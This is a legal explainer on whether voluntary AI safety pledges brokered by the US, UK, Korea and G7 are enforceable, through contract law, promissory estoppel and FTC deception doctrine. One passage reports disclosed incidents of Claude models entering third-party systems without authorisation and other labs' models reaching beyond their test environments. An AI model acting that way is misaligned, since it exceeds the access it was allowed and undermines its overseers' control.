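# The legal status and enforceability of government-brokered AI commitments

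## What are government-brokered AI commitments, and when does a promise bind in law?

Government-brokered AI commitments are public promises about safety that AI companies make at a government's request, without any law obliging them to. Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the G7 group of large economies have sought such promises from developers of frontier models, which are at or near the limit of current general capability. A company might promise to test a model before release, to guard its weights (the learned numbers that it runs on) against theft, or to hire an outside auditor. None of the texts contains a penalty for breaking a promise. Since the first commitments appeared, lawyers, journalists and campaigners have disagreed about whether a company that breaks its promise can still face legal consequences.

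Official titles favour the word "commitment". The plainer word is pledge: a public, voluntary undertaking by a company, in this case one that a government solicited and announced. A company that has publicly agreed to a pledge is a signatory, whether or not anyone there signed a document. The main instruments are these:

- July 2023, United States. The Biden administration announced eight pledges by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) runs from security testing and the protection of model weights to the labelling of AI-generated content and public reporting of what a system can and cannot do.
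- October 2023, G7. Under Japan's presidency the G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, eleven recommended actions for any organisation that develops advanced AI. No company signed it at publication.
- November 2023, United Kingdom. At a summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Separately, a smaller group of governments and leading developers backed government testing of new models before and after release.
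- May 2024, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each undertook to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models.
- September 2026, United States. President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX) agreed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It covers internal controls on models, independent audits and a board committee to review the results, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

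These texts share a label but differ in who made the commitments. States signed the Bletchley declaration, so a company cannot breach it. The Hiroshima code applies to a developer only once the developer says it follows the code. Most of the legal argument therefore concerns the two White House texts and the Seoul text, in which named companies made their own promises. Four of the seven original signatories from July 2023 (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) signed again in September 2026.

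### What the broker does

A government brokers a pledge when it asks companies for it, announces it and often helps draft it, but does not impose it by law. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibilities. A further meeting, on cybersecurity, followed at the companies' request. By July the administration had consulted twenty other governments about the pledges. It then brought seven companies to the White House and announced that it had "secured" their promises. In the same announcement, it promised an executive order and said it would pursue legislation.

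The second Trump administration has been a more active broker. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that by July 2026 the administration was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models. In September, Trump himself signed the Joint Commitment and posted the text on his social network, Truth Social.

The pledges were given deadlines in December, after the six signatories met a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of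 an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

A government in this position can offer publicity and raise the prospect of legislation, but a company can still walk away, so the text tends towards what every signatory will accept. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), by the American law firm Kelley Drye, notes that the companies behind the first White House pledges agreed only to what they wanted to, and that the pledges seemed to include nothing about the data used to train models. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) made a similar point about the Joint Commitment in the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, observing that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps in some form, or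 had promised them before.

### Duty, enforcement and other costs

Public debate about the pledges conflates three questions: whether a text creates a legal duty, whether someone can enforce it, and whether a breach has any other negative consequences. The answers can differ for the same promise.

Courts in common-law countries such as the United States and England generally treat a promise as a contract only if the other side gives something in return. A man who tells a friend he will help her move house and then stays in bed has broken a promise, but he had no legal duty to keep it. If she had hired a removal firm for $400, the firm would have had a legal duty to turn up. Courts make some exceptions, for instance where a person reasonably relied on a promise and lost money by it.

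A duty can be enforced only if someone has the power to bring it before a court or an agency, and the duty can outlast that power. In most American states, for example, a person who borrowed $500 still owes the money after the deadline for suing, but a court will dismiss the lender's suit if the borrower objects that the deadline has passed.

The reverse also happens, and it matters more for AI pledges. A café puts up a sign saying it gives a tenth of its takings to the local hospital. No law obliges the café to give anything away, and the hospital would ordinarily have no claim to the money. But if the café keeps all of it, a consumer-protection agency may be able to take action over the sign, because a separate statute forbids businesses to mislead their customers. The café had that duty before it promised anything, and the promise matters only as a fact in the case.

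An AI developer that breaks a commitment can also lose the trust of customers, staff, journalists and legislators, even if nobody sues. The public was already wary before the Joint Commitment existed. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken earlier that month, in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The damage from lost trust can exceed a fine, but it depends on outsiders finding out about the breach, and nobody can order a company to bear it.

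On the day of the signing, Trump called the Joint Commitment "almost like a constitution", and he also called it "morally binding". These descriptions show how easily legal and moral obligations are confused. American courts apply the constitution as law, but they don't enforce a promise that is only morally binding, which depends on conscience and reputation.

### Soft law, hard law and puffery

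Lawyers distinguish between hard law and soft law. Hard law consists of rules that create legal duties and that courts or agencies can enforce, such as a speed limit. Soft law consists of norms meant to guide conduct that no court or agency can enforce directly, such as an industry code of practice. An enforcer can sometimes reach a voluntary promise indirectly, through some other rule, as with the café's sign. A sanction is a legal penalty or other formal consequence attached to a breach, such as a fine. Bad publicity is not a sanction, even when it does more damage than a fine would.

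Soft law may work better when hard law backs it. *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (Levine, 2023) argues that self-regulation can succeed where it has clear aims, an independent body to write and apply the rules and, above all, a legal framework with an outside enforcer. Samuel Levine, then head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), spoke two months after the first White House pledges, for himself and not for the agency.

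Levine's main example was online privacy. In 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress to write privacy principles into law. Less than eighteen months later the agency dropped the request and set out instead to ensure that online services disclosed and followed their privacy policies. Companies had increased their efforts to regulate themselves after the call for legislation, and by his account those efforts collapsed once the agency dropped the request.

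That episode offers no controlled comparison, and the opinion surveys Levine cites measure how unhappy Americans are with the digital economy, not what a privacy statute would have achieved. It does show, however, that an agency that holds companies to their published policies can act only on what they chose to publish, so a company that promises less is less exposed to this kind of enforcement.

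The last term is puffery, which is praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, and for which the law gives no remedy. "The best coffee in town" is puffery, while "we roast our beans on the premises" is a claim that someone can check. The July 2023 pledges contain both kinds of language. The companies undertook to develop AI systems to "help address society's greatest challenges", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that they had not. They also undertook to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and whether they did so is a question of fact.

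### The disagreement over enforceability

Most commentators in July 2023 thought the pledges unenforceable. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported on the day of the announcement that they could not be enforced and were not new regulation. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights welcomed the promise to test models before release, but wanted Congress and the White House to legislate promptly because nobody could enforce the pledges. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement had not detailed any way of holding the companies to account.

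The Kelley Drye note, published on July 25, four days after the announcement, contradicted this view. It argued that the FTC could enforce the pledges, and that states could do the same under their own nearly identical laws. The argument rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A company that makes a public promise to consumers and breaks it may have deceived them, even if the promise was voluntary. The note acknowledged that the pledges' wording left the companies "wiggle room", and it did not offer FTC action as a substitute for legislation.

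Other firms agreed, with varying confidence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) found no enforcement terms in the announcement, but warned that a breach "could expose" the companies to the FTC's Section 5 authority. Woods Rogers' *White House “Voluntary” AI Pledge from Big Tech Signals Business Need* gives a similar warning to businesses drawing up their own AI policies.

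Distinguishing duty from enforcement resolves part of this dispute. The sceptics were mostly describing the White House text, which has no enforcement mechanism, while Kelley Drye was describing a statute that already applied to the companies before they made the commitments. Both descriptions can be accurate. But it remains disputed under American law whether a promise made at the White House, partly about models that did not yet exist, counts as a statement to consumers, and whether its wording is definite enough for an agency to prove it false. The law firms' confidence also warrants some caution, because they sell advice to companies and benefit from warning them about legal exposure, and because in July 2023 they were predicting how an agency would treat promises that were only days old.

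The Joint Commitment revived the argument. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that he left out the FTC. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Trump's list does not amend Section 5, though, and the dates that the companies accepted in December give an enforcer something more definite than the aspirations of 2023, because it can check whether a company has hired an external auditor by 31 December.

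## Do the signed texts create a legal duty or a penalty?

A commercial contract normally sets out what each side must do, how long the arrangement lasts, who checks performance, what happens after a breach and how a party can leave. AI companies made promises of their own in three texts: the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the Joint Commitment of 2026. None has a clause on breach or leaving, and only the White House commitments have one on when they end. The wording still matters because a court or agency that wanted to hold a company to its pledge would have to start from it.

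### The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, the White House published a fact sheet and a longer statement of the same eight pledges. Every item in the fact sheet uses the verb "commit to", but the commitments range from definite acts to something close to attitudes. Testing a system before release is an act with a deadline. The promise to invest in cybersecurity is much vaguer because it sets no amount, and an outsider could not easily show that a company had failed to "prioritize" research on societal risks. The wording on releasing model weights is weaker still. The companies promised to invest in protecting the weights, but they merely "agree that it is vital" to release them only when they intend to and have considered the security risks. This is a statement of opinion, which a company could still hold whatever it did with its weights.

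The longer statement has clauses on scope and duration. Where a pledge refers to particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 given as examples of that frontier. The testing pledge therefore did not cover the models in use in July 2023. How the scope clause applies to later models is less clear. If "current" means July 2023, the pledge covers almost every major release since. If it means the day of each release, a company could release a model slightly weaker than its best rival's, and the pledge would not require testing.

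The companies "intend" the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The clause does not specify whose regulations count, so a signatory could argue that a state or European statute has already ended its pledge, and a critic could reply that only a federal law would do so.

No one was assigned to monitor compliance, though the administration promised to "remind these companies of their responsibilities". Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

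### The 2024 Seoul commitments

The Seoul text is longer and firmer. The companies "undertake" to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and eight paragraphs list what they "will" do. They will assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment. They will set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they plan to stay below them, and describe what they will do if a model crosses one. If mitigations cannot keep the risks below those thresholds, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all.

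This promise goes further than any other in the three texts because it could stop a product. But each company sets its own thresholds, and a company that sets them high enough will never have to act on the promise.

The remaining paragraphs deal with governance and openness. Companies promise to assign staff and resources to the work and to report publicly on how they carry it out, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They also promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks, which a company would satisfy by reporting that outsiders take no part.

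Each signatory was to publish its safety framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, twenty organisations have agreed to the commitments, up from the original sixteen. The text has no end date, but it allows a company to change its approach as the science develops if it publicly explains the change. In practice, a signatory has no need to leave because it can rewrite its framework instead.

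In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments, because Google had released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing a full account of its safety testing at the same time. Google said it had kept its promises, and neither the British nor the Korean government had set up a body to decide who was right.

### The 2026 Joint Commitment

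On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed a document headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's preferred term for AI. The text takes up one page and the signatures another. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

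The document opens with a statement of belief, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the words quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It then describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. Each company implements "robust internal controls". These monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They are also meant to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
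2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices as models become more capable.

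Some news reports overstated the accord by saying that it "mandates" these steps. In Mascellino's summary, companies "should" establish the four layers. The signatories make their plainest promise near the end. They write that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that whether or not this happens, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The pledge therefore does not depend on any future statute, unlike the 2023 text, which was to lapse once regulation arrived. The wording also suggests that the signatories did not think the law already required these steps.

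Mascellino connects the clause on hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into third-party systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Under the wording reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the companies are to "implement robust internal controls" to prevent intrusions, but they do not promise that none will occur. After another intrusion, a company could reply that it had robust controls and that they failed.

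The third layer has a different gap, because the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai imagines a firm that helps to design a developer's controls, then examines them within a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. It would be hard to prove from the wording alone that this developer had broken its pledge. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but anyone can check the accord's text for the missing definitions.

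The accord sends the auditor's findings to a committee of the company's board, so the findings also stay inside the company. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency.

The accord lists no consequence for a company that ignores it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, answered criticism of this omission by arguing that security laws would punish companies that neglected the problem. Safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after the damage is done. Both may be right, but Sacks's argument implies that any punishment would have to come from outside the accord.

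### Did Trump appoint an overseer?

On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". According to Rugaber and colleagues, he also promised that, after consulting the industry, he would name someone within days to oversee the agreement.

Five days later he made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" and head of a new Super Intelligence Force. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael of the Defense Department. In the post announcing the Force, Trump described its job as coordinating the government's "engagement" with consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. NPR's account of the post mentions no role in overseeing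 the accord, and the Force's four listed members are well short of ten.

The Force has since moved closer to the role that Trump described. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period of work that runs to mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, it agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

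So Clayton is the nearest thing to the promised overseer, more because of what the Force does than because of any formal appointment to that post. But Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority. This means that Congress has not empowered it to make rules, demand documents or fine anyone. Its members have powers in their own agencies, and Ferguson's FTC can investigate and sue, but it could do so before the accord existed.

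The table sets out the terms of the three texts.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Joint Commitment, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies, later sixteen | Sixteen organisations, later twenty | Six companies |
| Operative verbs | "Commit to" test, share, invest, report, prioritise | "Undertake" to act responsibly; "will" assess, set thresholds, publish | "Should" establish four layers; "are committed to doing this" |
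| Scope | For pledges about particular models, only those above the "current" frontier | Each signatory's frontier models and systems | Frontier models in training and deployment |
| Duration | Until regulations on substantially the same issues take effect | No end date; safety framework due by February 2025 | No end date |
| Monitoring | None | Each company's own public reports | An auditor and a board committee at each company; Trump promised an overseer |
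| Consequence of breach | None | None | None |
| How to leave | No procedure | No procedure, but a company may change its approach if it explains why | No procedure |

### Are the pledges contracts?

A text without a penalty clause can still be a contract. Most contracts specify no punishment, and if one side breaches, a court compensates the other for its losses. US contract law varies by state, but courts in most states draw on the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's 1981 summary. Under the Restatement, a contract requires an offer that someone accepts, consideration (something given in exchange), terms definite enough to apply, and no sign that the parties intended not to be legally bound.

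**Offer and acceptance.** A public announcement can be an offer. In the English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a manufacturer advertised a £100 reward to anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza. The court made the company pay Louisa Carlill, who had done both. Unlike the advertisement, the AI pledges do not invite the public to do anything, so it is hard to see how a member of the public could accept them. A contract with the government is easier to imagine, especially in 2026, when the president signed the same page as the companies. But under the four layers, only the companies have anything to do, and Trump may have signed as a host or a witness.

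**Consideration.** A promise counts as consideration if one side seeks it in exchange for its own promise. The obvious candidate is a government promise not to regulate. The White House ruled that out in 2023 by announcing in the same fact sheet that it would pursue legislation. The argument has more support in 2026. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, and Trump promised on the same day never to "stifle" the technology.

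But Trump made that promise at a separate event before the signing, and to nobody in particular. The accord explicitly leaves regulation open. American courts are also reluctant to conclude that a government has contracted away its power to legislate unless the terms make that unmistakable, and a president cannot give up Congress's power.

A better argument is that the six companies made binding promises to one another, rather than to the government. One promise can be consideration for another, so perhaps Anthropic promised to hire an auditor in return for Meta's promise to do the same. A company that had paid for an audit would then have a claim against a rival that had not. The opening of the accord counts against this reading, because it makes each company responsible for "its own technology" and does not make any company's promise depend on another's. Even if a court accepted the theory,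 the company that sued would struggle to show what its rival's missing audit had cost it.

A contract's terms must be definite enough for a court to tell whether a breach has occurred and what remedy to give. A judge would have very little basis for deciding whether controls are "robust", but could determine whether a company has an external auditor. Some of the signatories' remarks suggest that the accord was unfinished. Amodei told reporters after the meeting that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion", and Zuckerberg, in Duball's report, called the accord "a start". The plan to meet and write standards later resembles what lawyers call an agreement to agree, which American courts usually decline to enforce, although some will enforce a duty to negotiate in good faith.

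**Intent to be bound.** Under the *Restatement*, people can make a contract without thinking about the law, but showing that they want no legal consequences can prevent one. The word "voluntary" does not settle the matter, because nearly all contracts are voluntary. Trump's phrase "morally binding" is stronger evidence against a contract, especially alongside his praise for "self-policing".

In *Rose and Frank Co v J R Crompton and Bros* (1925), an English dispute over carbon paper, the parties had written that their arrangement was not a legal agreement and that they "honourably" pledged themselves to it. The House of Lords held that the general arrangement was not binding, but enforced the individual orders placed under it. The comparison is imperfect because the carbon-paper firms put their disclaimer in the document, whereas Trump spoke to reporters outside the West Wing, and one signatory's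 description does not automatically bind the others. Still, a judge would find very little evidence that the six companies meant to expose themselves to lawsuits.

A contract with the United States would also be difficult to enforce in practice. The government would normally have to bring the case, and the same administration that chose a voluntary accord over regulation would decide whether to sue.

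### Reliance and third parties

Courts sometimes enforce a promise made without consideration, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. Under the *Restatement*, the doctrine applies when the promisor should reasonably have expected someone to act on the promise, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. A court may limit the remedy, for example to the money lost by relying on the promise. Dan Cohen, a political consultant in Minnesota, gave two newspapers information after their reporters promised to keep his name out of print. The editors published his name anyway, and he lost his job. In 1992 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld his $200,000 award under promissory estoppel.

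Cohen received a specific promise, made to him personally, and its breach directly caused his loss. Courts have been less willing to enforce companies' public statements, even when a government gave something in return. In the 1980s, Ypsilanti Township in Michigan granted General Motors tax relief after company representatives talked about continued production and employment at its Willow Run plant. When GM decided to move the work to Texas, a trial judge ordered it to stay. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that order in 1993, holding that GM had never promised to stay and that companies normally express hopes about jobs when they ask for tax breaks. An AI developer could similarly argue that its White House pledge expressed hopes rather than a promise, and that it received no tax relief in return.

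A business customer would probably have the best estoppel claim against an AI company. Suppose a bank reads that a developer has promised to bring in an external auditor, builds its fraud-detection system on that developer's model for that reason, and then learns that no auditor exists. If the bank has to rebuild the system, it can measure its loss. It would still have to prove that it chose the model because of the audit promise, and that it was reasonable to rely on an announcement in Washington when it could have asked for the same promise in its own contract. Many commercial contracts also state that they replace all earlier assurances.

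The government would find it even harder to show that it relied on the accord by not regulating. Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed technological change and an "elusive" consensus for the failure of earlier proposals. Federal legislation had therefore stalled for reasons unrelated to the companies' promises.

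Members of the public might instead claim as third-party beneficiaries. American law allows someone outside a contract to enforce it if the parties intended to benefit that person, but not if the benefit is incidental. The 2026 text supports such a claim somewhat, because its stated aim is to give each company, "its customers, and the public" confidence that the technology works as intended. But a third-party claim requires a valid contract. Even then, under the *Restatement*, members of the public ordinarily cannot recover their losses from a company that breaks its contract with the government, unless the contract makes the company liable to them.

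The US Supreme Court was similarly strict in *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the federal government that capped their prices for certain clinics. A county that ran some of those clinics sued the manufacturers for overcharging. The court held that the county could not sue, even though the price caps were meant to benefit such clinics, because Congress had left enforcement to the government. A person harmed by an unaudited AI model would have a weaker case, with no statute and probably no contract to rely on.

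### Why the *Nuclear Tests* rule does not reach companies

Under international law, a state's public promise can bind it even if the state gets nothing in return. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The following year the French president and several ministers publicly announced that France would end atmospheric tests after that summer's series. In December 1974 the court held that these statements legally bound France. Nobody had given France anything in return or formally accepted its promise, and the court required neither. It considered whether France had meant to bind itself, and reasoned from good faith that other states could rely on what France had said. Because France now had a legal duty to stop, the court found nothing left to decide.

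This rule belongs to the law between states, and only states can be parties to cases before that court. It therefore does not cover the AI pledges, although the chief executives also spoke to a worldwide audience on a serious subject. When the UN's International Law Commission set out principles on such declarations in 2006, it confined them to states and listed the people whose statements can always bind a state: heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers. Chief executives are not on that list and have no state to bind. American contract law has no general equivalent for companies. American courts start by asking what the other side gave in return, a question the international court put aside.

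Treating the accord as a declaration by Trump for the United States would not make it binding under the rule either, because its promises concern what the companies will do and it does not commit the United States to anything towards another country. The rule also requires an intention to be bound. In 1986 a chamber of the same court held that a remark to the press by the president of Mali, about accepting a commission's ruling on a border, did not bind Mali because nothing showed that he meant it to.

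### Promises drafted to bind

The simplest way for a government to make a promise binding is to write it into a purchase contract. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order on what he called "woke AI", which told federal agencies to put a set of "unbiased AI principles" into new contracts for large language models. A vendor that breaks those terms and does not fix the breach within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for taking its model out of service. People disagree about whether the principles are wise, or even clear, but the arrangement has the elements that the Joint Commitment lacks: payment for a product, conditions the vendor agrees to, and a stated consequence for breach. A contractor that knowingly lies about compliance in order to get paid can also face triple damages under the False Claims Act.

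OpenAI made another kind of binding promise in October 2025. It had begun as a non-profit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have sued to block the change. After long negotiations, Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, each on the basis of specific undertakings.

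Under those terms, the non-profit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders. The non-profit's safety and security committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can even halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also give notice before it significantly changes its governance.

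Less than a year later OpenAI signed the Joint Commitment, which also gives a board committee a role in safety. The committee receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems, but the Joint Commitment does not expressly allow it to stop a release. The 2025 undertakings are backed by two officials who had something OpenAI needed and who can sue if a charity's assets stop serving its purpose. They would not have to establish consideration first, because their power comes from charity law.

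Not every term in the California memorandum is precise, even though it was drafted to be enforced. OpenAI also promises to continue taking measures to mitigate risks to teenagers and others from its technology. That wording is hardly more precise than the White House pledges of 2023, and Bonta would have to show what measures it requires before he could prove that OpenAI had failed to take them.

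## How could a broken pledge be a deceptive practice under American law?

In a deception case, the FTC would argue that a company that broke its pledge had misled its customers, in breach of the ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Such a case avoids the main obstacles to a contract claim, because the FTC would not have to show that the company received anything for its promise or meant to be legally bound.

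### The deception test

The Act does not define "deceptive". The working definition comes from the *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to the chairman of a congressional committee. Two commissioners dissented, but a federal appeals court later cited the statement's test with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), as the advertisers' trade association ANA (2025) notes. In *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects the agency to apply the same test under its proposed AI policy.

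The FTC must establish three things:

1. The company made a representation, left something out or engaged in a practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

A representation can be express, such as "Outside experts tested this model," or implied, meaning that consumers infer it from the wording, layout or setting. The label on Listerine mouthwash once put a line about killing germs directly above a line about colds and sore throats, and the FTC concluded that the company had implied its product could prevent colds. The FTC can find some implied claims just by reading the advertisement, but for others it needs a consumer survey or expert testimony. An omission also counts if consumers needed the missing information to avoid being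 misled by what the company did say.

The FTC needs to show only that consumers were likely to be misled, not that any actually were. Its 1983 list of deceptive practices includes failing to perform promised services, and it cites a case involving Jay Norris, a mail-order company that promised prompt delivery and refunds but did not consistently provide either. A broken promise can therefore be deceptive, although Jay Norris made its promises to its customers, a more direct relationship than an AI company making a pledge at the White House has with its future users.

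The second element protects companies from far-fetched readings. An Ohio baker can sell "Danish pastry" even if a few customers think it came from Denmark. But the FTC judges the "net impression" of a whole advertisement or course of dealing, so accurate small print does not always correct a false headline. If a statement has two reasonable readings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one, even if only a significant minority of reasonable people read it that way. The FTC would judge an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and it would presumably treat a technical document for corporate software buyers similarly.

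A deception claim based on puffery fails at this stage because ordinary consumers do not take puffery seriously, but this exception has limits. The FTC once refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in a television antenna advertisement because the rest of the advertisement grossly exaggerated what the antenna could do. A company can also be liable for stating an opinion it does not honestly hold.

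The third element is materiality. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. The company can rebut a presumption with evidence. If no presumption applies, the FTC may need evidence that consumers care about the claim, such as a survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature.

### Kelley Drye's argument

In July 2023 the law firm Kelley Drye applied this test to the first White House pledges. The PDF of its note has no byline, but the firm had already hired Jessica Rich, who worked at the FTC for 26 years and directed its Bureau of Consumer Protection from 2013 until she left in 2017 (*Jessica Rich and Laura Riposo VanDruff, Two Former Senior FTC Officials*).

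The argument starts with a White House event at which senior officials from seven companies publicly affirmed eight principles, which the White House published on its website. Kelley Drye accepted that many of these principles were vague or concerned the future, but identified two that an enforcer could use immediately: the promises to test models internally and externally, and to report publicly what systems can and cannot do.

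Some of the companies then repeated the pledges on their own websites. OpenAI posted them and explained why they mattered, Google described its existing safety programmes, and Microsoft added commitments of its own, including one to follow a risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These pages help the FTC because a company that repeats a pledge on its own site is making it to visitors, many of whom are customers, and not just at a political event.

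The firm also argued that where a company makes a promise does not matter much. The FTC can act on a broken promise to consumers in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum, including a promise to follow voluntary principles. In a January 2024 blog post, the agency similarly warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. But the post was mainly about customer data, and its examples were promotional materials, terms of service and online marketplaces, which differ considerably from a ceremony with the president.

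Kelley Drye cited the idea of net impression in response to the complaint that the pledges left too much latitude. The FTC would consider what an ordinary consumer took from the statements rather than how a contracts lawyer would read them. The firm says the agency has used this approach in hundreds of cases over opaque privacy policies.

The law firm Proskauer's *Busy Week in AI* (2023), written on the day of the White House announcement, suggests more cautiously that the FTC might be able to investigate a false claim *about compliance* with the pledges. A company that breaks a promise such as "We will have outsiders test our models" can say that it meant it at the time, whereas a statement about past conduct, such as "We have kept our White House commitments," is either true or false when the company makes it. An enforcer would much rather have the second kind of statement, but a company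 can avoid making one by saying nothing further about its pledge.

A&O Shearman pointed out in *Biden Administration Secures Commitment* that neither the government nor the developers had suggested the pledges had the force of law. This observation is compatible with Kelley Drye's argument.

### What the earlier cases show

Kelley Drye relied on a series of cases about voluntary privacy programmes. Companies in these programmes agreed to follow written rules and told the public that they had agreed. The best known programme was the US-EU Safe Harbor, for American companies that wanted to transfer personal data from Europe. According to Hunton's *FTC Announces Settlement with Twelve Companies Falsely Claiming Compliance*, a company joined by certifying to the Department of Commerce that it complied with seven privacy principles. It had to renew the certification every year. The EU's highest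 court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020.

Most of the cases concerned false claims of membership. The FTC brought 39 enforcement actions under Safe Harbor, according to the Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges*. *Claiming Privacy Shield Participation on Your Website* reports 36 settlements over false claims of participation in Safe Harbor. The twelve companies in Hunton's report had let their certifications lapse but still described themselves as current members.

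The first Privacy Shield cases, in 2017, were similar. Decusoft, Md7 and Tru Communication all claimed to participate, but none had finished the steps for joining. Tru Communication, a printing business, had written that it would "remain compliant and current with Privacy Shield at all times". All three agreed to settlements that impose reporting requirements for twenty years. The FTC later said it had brought "dozens" of Privacy Shield cases.

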